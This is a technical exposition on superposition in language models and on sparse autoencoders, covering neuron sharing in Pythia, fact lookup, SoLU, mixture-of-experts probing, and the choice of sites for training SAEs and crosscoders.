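| Features on the circle | Radius α | Bias b |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.45 |
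| 20 | 4.5 | −19 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 |

As more features share the plane, they lie closer together, so the readout has to magnify the difference between neighbours more and subtract more of what they have in common.

But this construction has one ReLU for every feature, so it describes reading from a crowded residual stream, not sharing neurons. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and call the weights suggestive. They expect a similar cleaning step when neurons are shared, and think that crowding in the stream may occur together with crowding among neurons. A simpler explanation for the large negative biases in early layers may be that these layers detect many phrases, however many neurons they use for each. A neuron that detects a two-word phrase needs a negative bias even if it serves no other feature, as in ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

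### Composition and the missing count

A probe that needs three neurons may have found composition rather than superposition, as in Olah's eight-neuron code for coloured shapes. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player. If a layer has one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays soccer", no single neuron predicts the combination well, but all three together do. The probe result is the same as for "social security", even though each of the three features has its own neuron.

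A union of narrower features can also look like superposition. For example, a probe for athletes might select separate neurons for baseball, basketball and hockey players, but only one of them would fire for a given athlete. The three neurons for "social security" all tend to fire on the same phrase, so a union doesn't explain them.

Composition is harder to rule out. The neurons could represent three broad properties, and "social security" could be one of the few phrases that have all three. The neurons also activate on phrases with no obvious property in common, such as "prime factors" and "International Coven", which is evidence against composition. But a neuron could respond to a property that people have no word for. A layer could also use both, with composition for the attributes of people and superposition for fixed phrases.

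The larger gap in the evidence is that 21 compounds are far fewer than the 8,192 neurons in a layer of Pythia 1B, so they don't show that the layer represents more features than it has neurons. To fill this gap, Gurnee and colleagues argue that GPT-3, which has about 5 million neurons, probably stores information about more people than that. A name consists of several tokens whose meanings don't simply add up, so recognising it requires a nonlinear step.

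This argument makes sharing plausible for the model as a whole, but the definition applies to one layer. Different layers could recognise different names, or several layers could each do part of the work of recognising a single name. A larger probing study could count features directly, but successful probes alone would not establish sharing, because Hänni and colleagues showed that a linear readout can extract the ANDs of many pairs of inputs even from a layer with random weights. Researchers would also have to show that later layers use the recovered features. The evidence for the 21 compounds comes from activations and weights, and doesn't include this step.

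### Looking up athletes' sports

The *Fact Finding* project (2023), by a Google DeepMind team including Nanda, studied the computation Pythia 2.8B uses to recall whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. Neither the first name nor the surname alone is enough to determine the sport.

They reduced the part of the model that looks up an athlete's sport to five consecutive MLP layers. Attention in the first two layers brings the first name to the surname's position, so the input to the five MLPs is approximately the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. After the fifth MLP, a linear readout gives the sport. This reduced model gave the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

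The team first tested a simple form of neuron sharing. In this hypothesis, many neurons each detect several full names directly from the two input vectors, and each neuron writes out everything the model knows about the people it detects. Adding up several such neurons would identify the person, as with "social security". Google DeepMind tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all three failed:

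- The five MLPs should work independently of one another. But when the team blocked the path from one MLP to another, performance fell, especially for paths starting at the first of the five.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost unrelated, except for a moderate correlation between the years of his NBA draft and an Olympics.
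- The neurons that contribute directly to the answer should combine the two names themselves. For most of these neurons, earlier layers had already done much of the combining.

For the last test, the team needed a measure of how far a neuron's response to a full name exceeds the sum of its responses to the parts. They averaged the neuron's activation in four cases and calculated

excess = (both names) − (first name only) − (surname only) + (neither name).

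| What the neuron computes | Both | First name only | Surname only | Neither | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two names | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

They then compared the excess after the GELU with the excess already in the neuron's input. The median contribution from a neuron's own GELU was only about 23% of the total excess. The measurement involved several subjective choices, such as which neurons to include, but the team reports that other choices gave similar results.

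A second hypothesis was that the early MLPs turn each full name into a nearly unique code that contains no information about the sport, and that later MLPs use the code to look up the sport. Its strict version also failed, because a linear probe could already predict the sport partway through the early layers. The probe's accuracy improved fairly smoothly with depth, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The MLPs also gave larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, although a step that only scrambles names into codes should treat both alike.

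If an MLP processed first names and surnames additively, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same sum as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most of the MLPs went 60 to 70% of the way towards removing this regularity. A weaker version of the hypothesis may therefore hold, in which the early layers partly separate the names while also starting to retrieve the sport, but the team found this version very hard to test.

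One neuron did have a fairly clear role. It activated more for baseball players than for other athletes, and replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Yet it also fired on "External" in the heading "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". There is no clear explanation for "External", but a commenter suggested one for "goal". The neuron also lowers the score for American football, a sport without goals, so "goal" may be evidence against that sport rather than an unrelated meaning.

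Google DeepMind describes the attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup as mostly a failure. The results show that many neurons across several layers jointly contribute to recalling a fact, and they rule out a simple detector for each athlete. They do not show superposition, because the data covered only about 1,500 athletes, while each of the five MLPs has 10,240 neurons. These neurons presumably also help recall many facts outside the data, but the experiment did not count those facts. The experiment also shows a weakness in counting features one layer at a time, since a name may be only partly recognised in any single layer.

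### An activation function that discourages sharing

If layers benefit from sharing neurons, making it harder should reduce a model's performance. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this by replacing GELU with a function they call SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

The softmax gives each neuron a positive share that grows steeply with its input, and the shares add up to 1, so strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. In a layer with eight neurons, a feature that puts an input of 4 on one neuron and 0 on the rest gives an output of about 3.5. A feature of the same length that puts 2 on each of four neurons gives only 0.44 on each, so its output is about a quarter as long. This makes training more likely to give a feature one neuron instead of several.

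With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The researchers then added a normalisation step after the SoLU. In models of up to 50 billion parameters, this reduced the difference in performance to the equivalent of changing the model's size by at most 5%.

To see whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, evaluators looked at passages on which a neuron fired strongly, without knowing which kind of model it came from. They had one to two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each model:

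| Models | Interpretable with the usual function | Interpretable with SoLU and normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The improvement in the smaller models is too large and consistent to be chance. In the 64-layer model it is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so SoLU did not cause the whole improvement.

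The normalisation may also have concealed features instead of removing them. It rescales every vector to a standard size, so a weak pattern spread over many neurons becomes large again when no single neuron dominates. Elhage and colleagues looked for this effect in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this meaning. Many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after the normalisation than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the researcher found the difference striking.

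The SoLU researchers later became more pessimistic about their interpretability measure, because a neuron with one meaning at its strongest activations can have other meanings at weaker ones, as in the absolute-value network. SoLU may therefore have made each neuron's main feature clearer without reducing the number of features that share the neuron.

Elhage and colleagues found that performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when the normalisation let them through, which they regard as circumstantial evidence for superposition. However, they had originally added the normalisation to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. If SoLU alone trained badly and the normalisation fixed that, performance would have fallen and recovered in the same way, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

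### Neurons for French and Go code

Some features do seem to have neurons of their own. Gurnee and colleagues expected this of context features, which describe a whole passage, such as whether it is in French or contains Python code. They averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained probes to identify the passage's language, programming language or source. They found neurons that fired almost only in French text, in Go code, or in US patent documents. For example, many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in Pythia 1B fired on it only in Go code.

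The researchers then set individual context neurons to zero and measured the model's loss. The loss rose in the matching context and barely changed elsewhere, so the model uses these neurons. Zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French passages by an average of 8% in Pythia 70M, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

The effect became about 40 times smaller while the number of neurons grew 43-fold, from 12,288 to 524,288. With only two models to compare, the match may be a coincidence, but it could also arise if the larger model gave a similar share of its neurons to French. Gurnee and colleagues report that features sometimes split into narrower ones as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet. Removing one of these narrower neurons would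 do less damage than removing the single broad one.

It is difficult to prove that even a clean context neuron represents no other features. The French neuron also fired on French names within text in other languages, and many of the code neurons did not fire on code comments. A more precise description of each neuron's feature might account for these responses. A very rare second feature is a bigger problem because it could be missing from a random sample and have too little effect on averages to be noticed. The language data was also limited in style and topic, since most of it came from European Parliament proceedings.

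The context neurons show that neuron sharing has limits, but they don't contradict it. A context feature is important and stays active for hundreds of tokens, so it would interfere with almost any feature that shared its neuron. In the toy networks, too, the most important features had dedicated neurons and the rest shared neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found their clearest shared neurons in early layers and most of their context neurons in middle layers, and suggest that the way features are coded changes between the two.

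Later work makes this division less clear. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a way to find hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small that respond to the general context. The method approximates the combined output of several attention heads by a linear summary of the surrounding text. It can then identify the neurons from the model's weights and a single sample text, including neurons that never fired on that text. These neurons may also respond to other features, so the result shows that early layers detect context, but not that they have neurons dedicated to it. Shared neurons can still be useful units for explaining a model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons form as sparse a feature basis as SAEs, a result discussed in the comparison with transcoders.

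### Mixture-of-experts models

The experiments so far used models with one MLP per layer. Many recent large models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace that MLP with a collection of smaller MLPs called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token, so the model can have many more neurons without computing all of them every time. Having more neurons might reduce the need for features to share them.

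Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested whether models share neurons among features by using sparse probes for 58 concepts in 12 models. In the mixture-of-experts models, a probe on a single neuron often detected a concept nearly as well as a probe on a larger set of neurons, while single-neuron probes did much worse in ordinary models. The difference was larger in models that activate a smaller share of their experts. It also appeared between the related models OLMoE and OLMo-7B, although the ordinary OLMo-7B uses seven times as many parameters per token.

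The probes don't establish Herbst and colleagues' conclusion that the experts' neurons come close to having a single meaning. A good one-neuron probe shows that a neuron detects a concept, but not that it detects nothing else. In the Pythia models, single neurons also detected compound words almost perfectly, yet the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases.

The comparison also favours the mixture-of-experts models in two ways. First, the researchers reported the best result over every layer and every expert, so a model with 64 experts per layer has 64 candidates in each layer where an ordinary model has one. Second, they tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it, which can change the share of examples that contain the concept. Their score, F1, combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of positive examples it finds. A probe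 that always answers "yes" scores 0.67 on balanced data, but 0.95 if 90% of an expert's tokens contain the concept, unless the researchers rebalance the data after routing. The advantage over ordinary models may be real, but its size is uncertain.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured sharing more directly in six models. They scored each neuron's contribution to the layer's output using its activation, the length of its output vector and the router's weight for its expert. For nine groups of text, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Two samples from the same group shared 58–74% of these neurons, and samples from different groups shared 15–24%. Random selections would share about 6%.

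Different kinds of text therefore use considerably different but overlapping sets of neurons. On average, only 28 to 40% of the neurons selected for a group were exclusive to it. Some of the others may still serve a single subject, because several subjects appeared in two groups, once as ordinary text and once as multiple-choice questions. Experts also generally served several groups, although 13 to 23% of them held a disproportionate share of a given group's exclusive neurons, and the router tended to prefer these experts for that kind of text.

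A neuron that matters for both medicine and computer code isn't necessarily polysemantic. It might respond to a full stop or a common word, and Zhou and colleagues found that tokens common to all the groups explain part of the overlap. A neuron that matters only for medicine could still be polysemantic if it responds to dozens of unrelated medical terms. Measuring superposition would require dividing these broad subjects into individual features and counting how many of them the neurons of one layer can compute.

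## Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, the neurons and the MLP output

To divide a model's activity into individual features, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders. They can train one on the residual stream, on the neurons of an MLP layer, or on the vector that the layer adds to the stream. The method is the same, but the vectors contain different things, so the conclusions researchers can draw from a latent depend on the site.

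### What an SAE optimises

Let x be an activation vector with n numbers. An SAE with M latents, where M is usually much larger than n, computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The first line is the encoder, which turns x into M strengths, most of them zero. The second is the decoder, which adds up the latents' directions (the columns d₁, d₂, … of W_dec) in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant. The decoder is the same weighted sum as in the storage model, except that training has to find the directions. Templeton and colleagues minimise the average of

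|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, increases the loss when latents are active, and λ sets its weight. Including the length |dᵢ| prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by halving all its strengths and doubling the lengths of its directions, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

The L1 penalty also makes the SAE underestimate strengths, a problem known as shrinkage. Suppose a single feature is present at strength s and a latent has exactly the right direction, with length 1. The loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, avoid this by charging λ for each active latent regardless of its strength, which is an L0 penalty. The best choice is then f = s if s² is above λ, and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.4, the two penalties give:

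| True strength | Best value with L1 | Best value with L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Lieberum and colleagues produce this kind of cut-off by replacing the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

The L1 and L0 penalties can both favour the wrong latents. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and are often active together at strength 1. When both are active, the L1 penalty is 2λ if each feature has its own latent, but only √2λ if a single latent represents the combination, because the combined vector has length √2. The L0 penalty falls from 2λ to λ. Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that wide SAEs use some of their extra latents for such combinations instead of for new features.

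The encoder is deliberately simple. It has one matrix and one ReLU, which makes it about as powerful as the neurons that read the stream. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, considered iterative algorithms that recover sparse features better, but worried that these might find features the model itself cannot access.

The objective also doesn't depend on which axes are privileged. If we rotate every activation vector, we can rotate the encoder and decoder to match, and the strengths and the loss stay the same. Training an SAE on neurons therefore makes no use of the privileged neuron axes, which matter only afterwards, when a researcher inspects which neurons a latent's direction involves.

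For Pythia 1B, the three sites compare as follows:

| Site | Width | Contents | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after a layer | 2,048 | The embedding and everything that layers have written so far | Bottleneck |
| Neurons of one layer | 8,192 | Activations just before the output matrix | Neuron |
| MLP output of one layer | 2,048 | What this MLP adds to the stream | Both |

### The residual stream

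Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream because it is narrower than an MLP layer and because training there partly avoids the problem of features spread over several layers. They chose the middle layer because they expected it to contain abstract features.

The difference in width has a large effect on the autoencoder's size, because each latent has an encoder weight and a decoder weight for every number in x. In Pythia 1B, a dictionary of 131,072 latents would have about 540 million weights on the residual stream and 2.1 billion on the neurons of a single layer. The second figure is about twice the number of parameters in the whole language model.

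Templeton and colleagues use the term cross-layer superposition for features that are spread over several layers. They argue that training often doesn't favor putting a feature in one particular layer, so several layers may each write part of it. For example, suppose the MLPs of layers 3 and 5 write 0.4 and 0.6 along the same direction. An SAE trained on either output gets only part of the feature, and 0.4 may be too weak to activate a latent. In the residual stream after layer 5, the two parts add up to a strength of 1. But if layer 9 also writes part of the feature, an SAE trained there misses that part.

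The disadvantage of the residual stream is that it adds the layers' outputs together, so a latent in the middle of the model can show that a property is readable there, but not which layer computed it. The encoder allows a partial check, because a latent's value before the activation function is also a sum, with one term for each layer, one for the embedding and a constant. A large term for a layer shows that the layer wrote along the direction that the latent reads. But that layer may only have passed on a feature computed earlier, and the term does not explain how any layer computed it.

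A residual latent could be a copy of one neuron's output. To test this, Templeton and colleagues randomly sampled latents from their dictionary of a million and compared each latent's activity with that of every neuron in earlier layers. For 82% of the sample, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, so most of these latents are not simple copies of neurons. The comparison doesn't show whether several neurons computed each feature together, because a low correlation could also arise if one neuron contributed to many features.

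Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale, from its presence in an activation vector to an explanation of the network's computation. A residual latent that matches a concept supports a claim near the bottom of the scale. If changing the latent's strength also changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the claim is stronger because later layers respond to that direction. This stronger claim still describes how the model uses a stored feature, not how it computed the feature.

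### The neurons

Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid superposition by training models with very sparse neuron activations, in some cases with only one neuron active at a time. The neurons remained polysemantic, and a small calculation suggests why. Suppose four contexts, A to D, are equally common and each has its own correct next token, and a model has a single neuron that is either on or off.

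- If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If it responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The neuron with two meanings is better, even with only one neuron and no overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not produce neurons with one meaning each, and decided to decompose the neurons of an ordinary model after training.

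"Towards Monosemanticity" trained SAEs on 8 billion vectors of neuron activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents. Most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096 latents, of which 168 were dead and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The remaining 3,636 amount to about seven per neuron.

One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, which rarely occur together. The researchers searched the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found only one example with Arabic script across all neurons.

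In the latent's direction, 27 neurons have coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value. A random unit vector in 512 dimensions would have about 12, so this direction is only moderately concentrated on particular neurons. The three coefficients largest in absolute value are negative, although a ReLU neuron's output cannot be. A negative coefficient means the latent lowers the neuron's reconstructed output below what the constant and the other active latents would give. A latent's direction is therefore not just a list of the neurons that fire for its feature.

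Bricken and colleagues then compared the interpretability of latents and neurons more generally. One author scored how well an explanation fitted each unit, without knowing which units were latents. To avoid looking only at the strongest activations, he scored 412 ranges of activation strength across 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and a score above 8 meant the unit was quite interpretable. In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and then used it to judge which output tokens the unit makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

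The comparison is convincing evidence that latents are easier to interpret, but part of the advantage may come from the method. When the researchers shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the transformer and trained another SAE on the shuffled model, many of its latents each responded to a single token, such as "file". These latents are easy to explain and can appear without any learned structure. Most of the shuffled model's other latents made no sense, though, so the trained model's more complex latents must reflect something it learned.

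The effects on the output are stronger evidence, because the SAE's training doesn't use the weights that follow the neurons. The Arabic latent makes Arabic tokens more likely, and removing it makes the model worse at predicting them. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the Arabic latent's. Replacing all the neuron activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP's reduction in loss, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%.

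We again cannot infer the number of features from the number of latents. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, and a researcher could count them as one feature or as many.

A neuron SAE also can't show that the layer computes a feature, because it uses only the activations after the nonlinear function. Whether a token is in Arabic script, for example, is largely determined by the token itself, so the MLP may have received this feature from the embedding and passed it on. Finding out what the layer contributed requires comparing its input with its output, as a transcoder does.

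### The MLP output

An SAE on the MLP output reconstructs only what one MLP layer adds to the residual stream. If a latent is active on a token, that layer wrote the corresponding vector at that token, although it may have copied the vector from its input. The main disadvantage of an SAE on the residual stream is that it doesn't show which layer wrote a vector.

The MLP output can also show changes that are invisible in the stream afterwards. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 before an MLP, and the MLP writes −1 along its direction, leaving no trace of the feature in the stream. An SAE on the MLP output can still represent the removal, using a separate latent that points in the opposite direction because a latent's strength cannot be negative. If neighbouring layers cancel parts of each other's output as often as Patrawala and colleagues report, many MLP-output latents may represent such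 corrections.

However, the MLP output lacks some information about the individual neurons. In Pythia 1B, the output matrix maps 8,192 neurons to 2,048 numbers, so it sends at least 6,144 independent directions in neuron space to zero. Two patterns of neuron activity that differ only along these directions produce the same output vector, and no SAE on the output can distinguish them. Later layers can't distinguish them either, so the output still contains everything needed to study the layer's effect on the rest of the model. An SAE on the neurons has the opposite weakness, because it is trained to reconstruct all 8,192 activations, including differences that the output matrix discards.

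Both kinds of superposition affect the MLP output at once. Suppose feature A is present and B is absent. Because A and B share neurons, the layer wrongly computes a strength of ⅓ for B, as happened with the false pair in the eight-input example. The output matrix then writes A and B along directions with a dot product of 0.1. The layer's output is w_A + ⅓w_B, and a projection onto B's direction gives

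0.1 + ⅓ ≈ 0.43.

The 0.1 comes from overlap between directions in the bottleneck, and a better readout of the same vector could remove it. The false ⅓ comes from sharing neurons. It is part of what the layer wrote, so an accurate SAE should reproduce it. If a latent for B is weakly active on this token, we can't tell from its strength alone which source is responsible.

### Reconstruction and loss across sites

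Gemma Scope lets researchers compare two of these sites within the same model. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on Google's open Gemma 2 models at three sites in each layer: the attention heads' output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers the same sites in the newer Gemma 3 models, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced it that December. Neither release includes SAEs on the neurons.

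| Models | Latents per SAE at all three places, every layer | Residual stream only, selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 and 65,536 | up to 1 million |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 and 131,072 | up to 1 million |
| Gemma 2 27B | none | 131,072 |
| Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | about 16,000 and 256,000 | up to 1 million |

Lieberum and colleagues measured the share of the activations' variance that the SAE's reconstruction left unexplained, and how much the model's loss rose when they replaced the activations with that reconstruction. At the same number of active latents, the unexplained variance was roughly the same for all three places, but the loss consistently rose more for SAEs on the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3.

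Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because a layer's output is usually only a small part of the stream. For example, suppose an MLP's output has 5% of the stream's variance, and an SAE at either site leaves 20% of the variance there unexplained. The error in the MLP output is then 1% of the stream's variance, while the error in the stream itself is 20%. The stream SAE has to reconstruct everything the earlier layers have passed on, and later attention and MLP layers can get that information only from the reconstruction.

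A larger rise in loss is therefore not evidence that residual SAEs find worse features. A fairer comparison would divide each rise by the rise from removing the activations altogether, as Bricken and colleagues did for their one-layer model. Lieberum and colleagues note that replacing the stream with its average raises the loss far more than replacing one layer's output with its average, so this correction would reduce the difference between the sites and might even reverse it.

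The error also depends on a token's position in the text, and the pattern differs between sites. For MLP outputs in the middle of Gemma 2 9B, the error rose over roughly the first ten tokens and then fell slightly. For attention outputs and the residual stream, it kept rising before levelling off. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that MLPs do a lot of work that needs little earlier text, such as recognising short phrases. This fits the results on compound words in Pythia, but the error curves alone can't show what the MLPs are doing.

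The mismatch between variance and loss arises because the objective penalises all errors of the same size equally, whether or not later layers respond to them. To address this, McDougall and colleagues trained a few of their SAEs a little further with an extra term that penalises changes in the model's predictions. They also penalised latents that fire very often, which eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. This makes a dictionary tidier, but if the model has a feature present on a third of all tokens, no single latent can represent it.

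### One feature in many dictionaries

Separate SAEs trained on the residual stream at different layers tend to learn the same feature repeatedly. If layer 5 writes a feature and no later layer removes it, the feature is in the input of every SAE from layer 5 onwards, and each of these SAEs needs a latent for it. Each SAE starts training from different random weights, so these latents have unrelated positions in their dictionaries and slightly different directions, and nothing identifies them as the same feature.

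McDougall and colleagues ran into this duplication when they tried to build a multi-layer dictionary by joining single-layer SAEs. Many of the latents they had selected from different layers represented roughly the same concept. To avoid this, they started with the earliest layer and, for each latent they chose, excluded the most similar latent in each later SAE. They measured similarity by the dot product between the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction. This is how strongly the later latent would respond to the earlier one's output if the residual stream carried it forward unchanged.

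There are two ways to give a persisting feature a single latent from the start. A multi-layer SAE uses the same encoder and decoder at every layer. A crosscoder reads several layers together and gives each latent one strength but a separate direction at each layer. For a feature that persists through three layers, the intended results are:

| Method | Latents | Directions | Strengths per token |
|---|---|---|---|
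| Separate SAEs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Multi-layer SAE | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Crosscoder | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one SAE per model on the residual vectors from all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. With 32 active latents per vector, the SAEs for five Pythia models left 8 to 11% of the variance unexplained and raised the model's loss by 0.40 to 0.57. The two measures again agreed poorly for other models. The SAE for Gemma 2 2B left less variance unexplained than the one for Llama 3.2 3B (21% against 30%), but raised the loss about four times as much.

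Lawson and colleagues found that on any one token, a latent was often active at only a single layer, although they had expected it to switch on at some layer and stay on for the rest of the model. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, individual latents were active at many different layers. The variance of each latent's activity over the layers was about a hundred times greater across all tokens than within one token.

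One possible reason is that a feature's direction changes as it moves through the model, so a latent with a fixed direction no longer matches it. Lawson and colleagues tested this by using a learned linear map at each layer to translate its vectors into the form used at the last layer before passing them to the autoencoder. The pattern hardly changed, which counts against this explanation, though the maps were trained to predict output tokens and may not have aligned every feature. Another possible reason is the limit of 32 latents, since a feature that persists at the same strength can drop out of the top 32 when later layers write stronger ones. In larger models, where neighbouring layers have more similar residual vectors, latents were active at more layers.

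Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced crosscoders in what they describe as a preliminary note. If xₗ is the residual vector at layer l, a basic crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σ Eₗxₗ + b), summed over the layers, and x̂ₗ = Dₗf + cₗ for each layer.

The crosscoder has a separate decoder Dₗ for each layer, so one latent can represent a feature whose direction changes between layers. But a latent has only one activation per token, so its contributions to different layers always have the same relative sizes. If a layer strengthens a feature on some tokens and removes it on others, the crosscoder needs at least one more latent to describe the difference.

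McDougall and colleagues used "weakly causal" crosscoders, in which each latent reads from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones. This prevents a latent from using later activations to reconstruct earlier ones. It also makes the decoder large, because each allowed pair of layers needs its own matrix. Four layers have 10 such pairs, and a 26-layer model would have 351. The Gemma Scope 2 crosscoders cover only four layers of each model, between 25% and 85% of the way through.

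A crosscoder can also hide computation. Suppose layer 10 always computes feature B when A is present, and B never occurs without A. One crosscoder latent can then represent A in the stream before layer 10 and both A and B after it. The reconstruction is accurate and the dictionary is smaller, but the step from A to B no longer appears as a connection between two latents. Crosscoders are therefore a poor way to find out what a particular MLP does, though they work well for listing what the stream carries over many layers.

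### Choosing a site for "social security"

If we want to know whether the phrases "social security" and "prime factors" share neurons in a particular layer of Pythia 1B, the neurons are the right site for a sparse autoencoder, even though the vector of neuron activations is four times as wide as the residual stream or the MLP output.

A residual latent for "social security" would show that the model has recognised the phrase by a given layer, but not which layer recognised it. An MLP-output latent would show that this layer writes something specific to the phrase, but many different patterns of neuron activations could produce the same output. Only a neuron latent has a direction with one coefficient for each of the 8,192 neurons, and we can compare these coefficients between the two phrases.

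After training the SAE, we would proceed as follows:

1. Find the latents that are active on each phrase and inactive on the controls that Gurnee and colleagues used, such as "social" followed by a different word.
2. List the neurons with large coefficients in both directions. Since coefficients can be negative or misleading, also check that these neurons really fire on both phrases.
3. Multiply each shared neuron's typical activation by the length of its output vector, and discard neurons that write almost nothing to the stream.
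4. Set the remaining shared neurons to their average values and measure how much worse the model predicts the text after each phrase. Do the same with randomly chosen neurons that are about equally active.

If the shared neurons matter for both phrases and the random ones do not, the model uses the same neurons for two unrelated phrases. This result would cover only one pair of features, and it would not show how the neurons detect the phrases.

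The best place to train an SAE depends on the question. For monitoring whether a model is currently representing a concept, the residual stream is better, since it collects the contributions of all earlier layers and needs only one dictionary. For finding which MLP first writes "social security" to the stream, SAEs on the MLP outputs of successive layers are the natural choice. They need a quarter as much compute per latent as SAEs on the neurons of all 16 layers.

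## What each kind of superposition requires of an explanation

Suppose we find one latent in Pythia 1B's residual stream for "the previous word is 'social'" and another, one layer later, for the phrase "social security". We then know something about what the model stores before and after the layer, but not how the layer computes the second latent from the first.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. Each step has different requirements for the two kinds of superposition.

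| Step | Features stored in the residual stream | Features computed by shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Find the feature directions | Find the weights that work together |
| Describe | Give a readout for each feature | Explain how inputs become outputs through neurons that serve other features at the same time |
| Test | Show that later layers use the feature | Show that the account predicts the output for new combinations of features |

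### Readable features that the model does not use

Reading a feature accurately from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough untrained MLP layer with random input weights makes the AND of every pair of its inputs linearly readable, provided that each input has its own coordinate and only a few are active at once.

The readout uses the same combination of signs as the readout for Newgas's trained layer, and changing the pattern of signs gives the readout for a different pair of inputs. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 such readouts, one for each pair, and the rest of the network may use none of them.

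Hänni and colleagues suggest this could explain why researchers have successfully trained probes for arbitrary logical combinations of concepts in language models. They warn that even a direction explaining 80% of a concept's variance may be weak evidence that the model uses the concept, and they are cautious about SAE latents for the same reason.

The usual remedy is to change a feature's value and see whether the output changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that this test can mislead too, because the change may activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. Consider an activation vector that is (1, 0) when a feature is present and (−1, 0) when it is absent. No later layer reads the first number, but later layers would respond if the second changed.

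Now we test the direction (1, 1)/√2, which does predict the feature. In an input without the feature, we replace the component along this direction with the one from an input that has the feature. This adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0) and gives (0, 1). The output changes because the second number has changed, even though the model uses neither number to pass on this feature on ordinary inputs. To catch the error, we would have to check whether the part of the direction that later layers read varies on ordinary inputs.

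### Why the effect of a feature depends on the input

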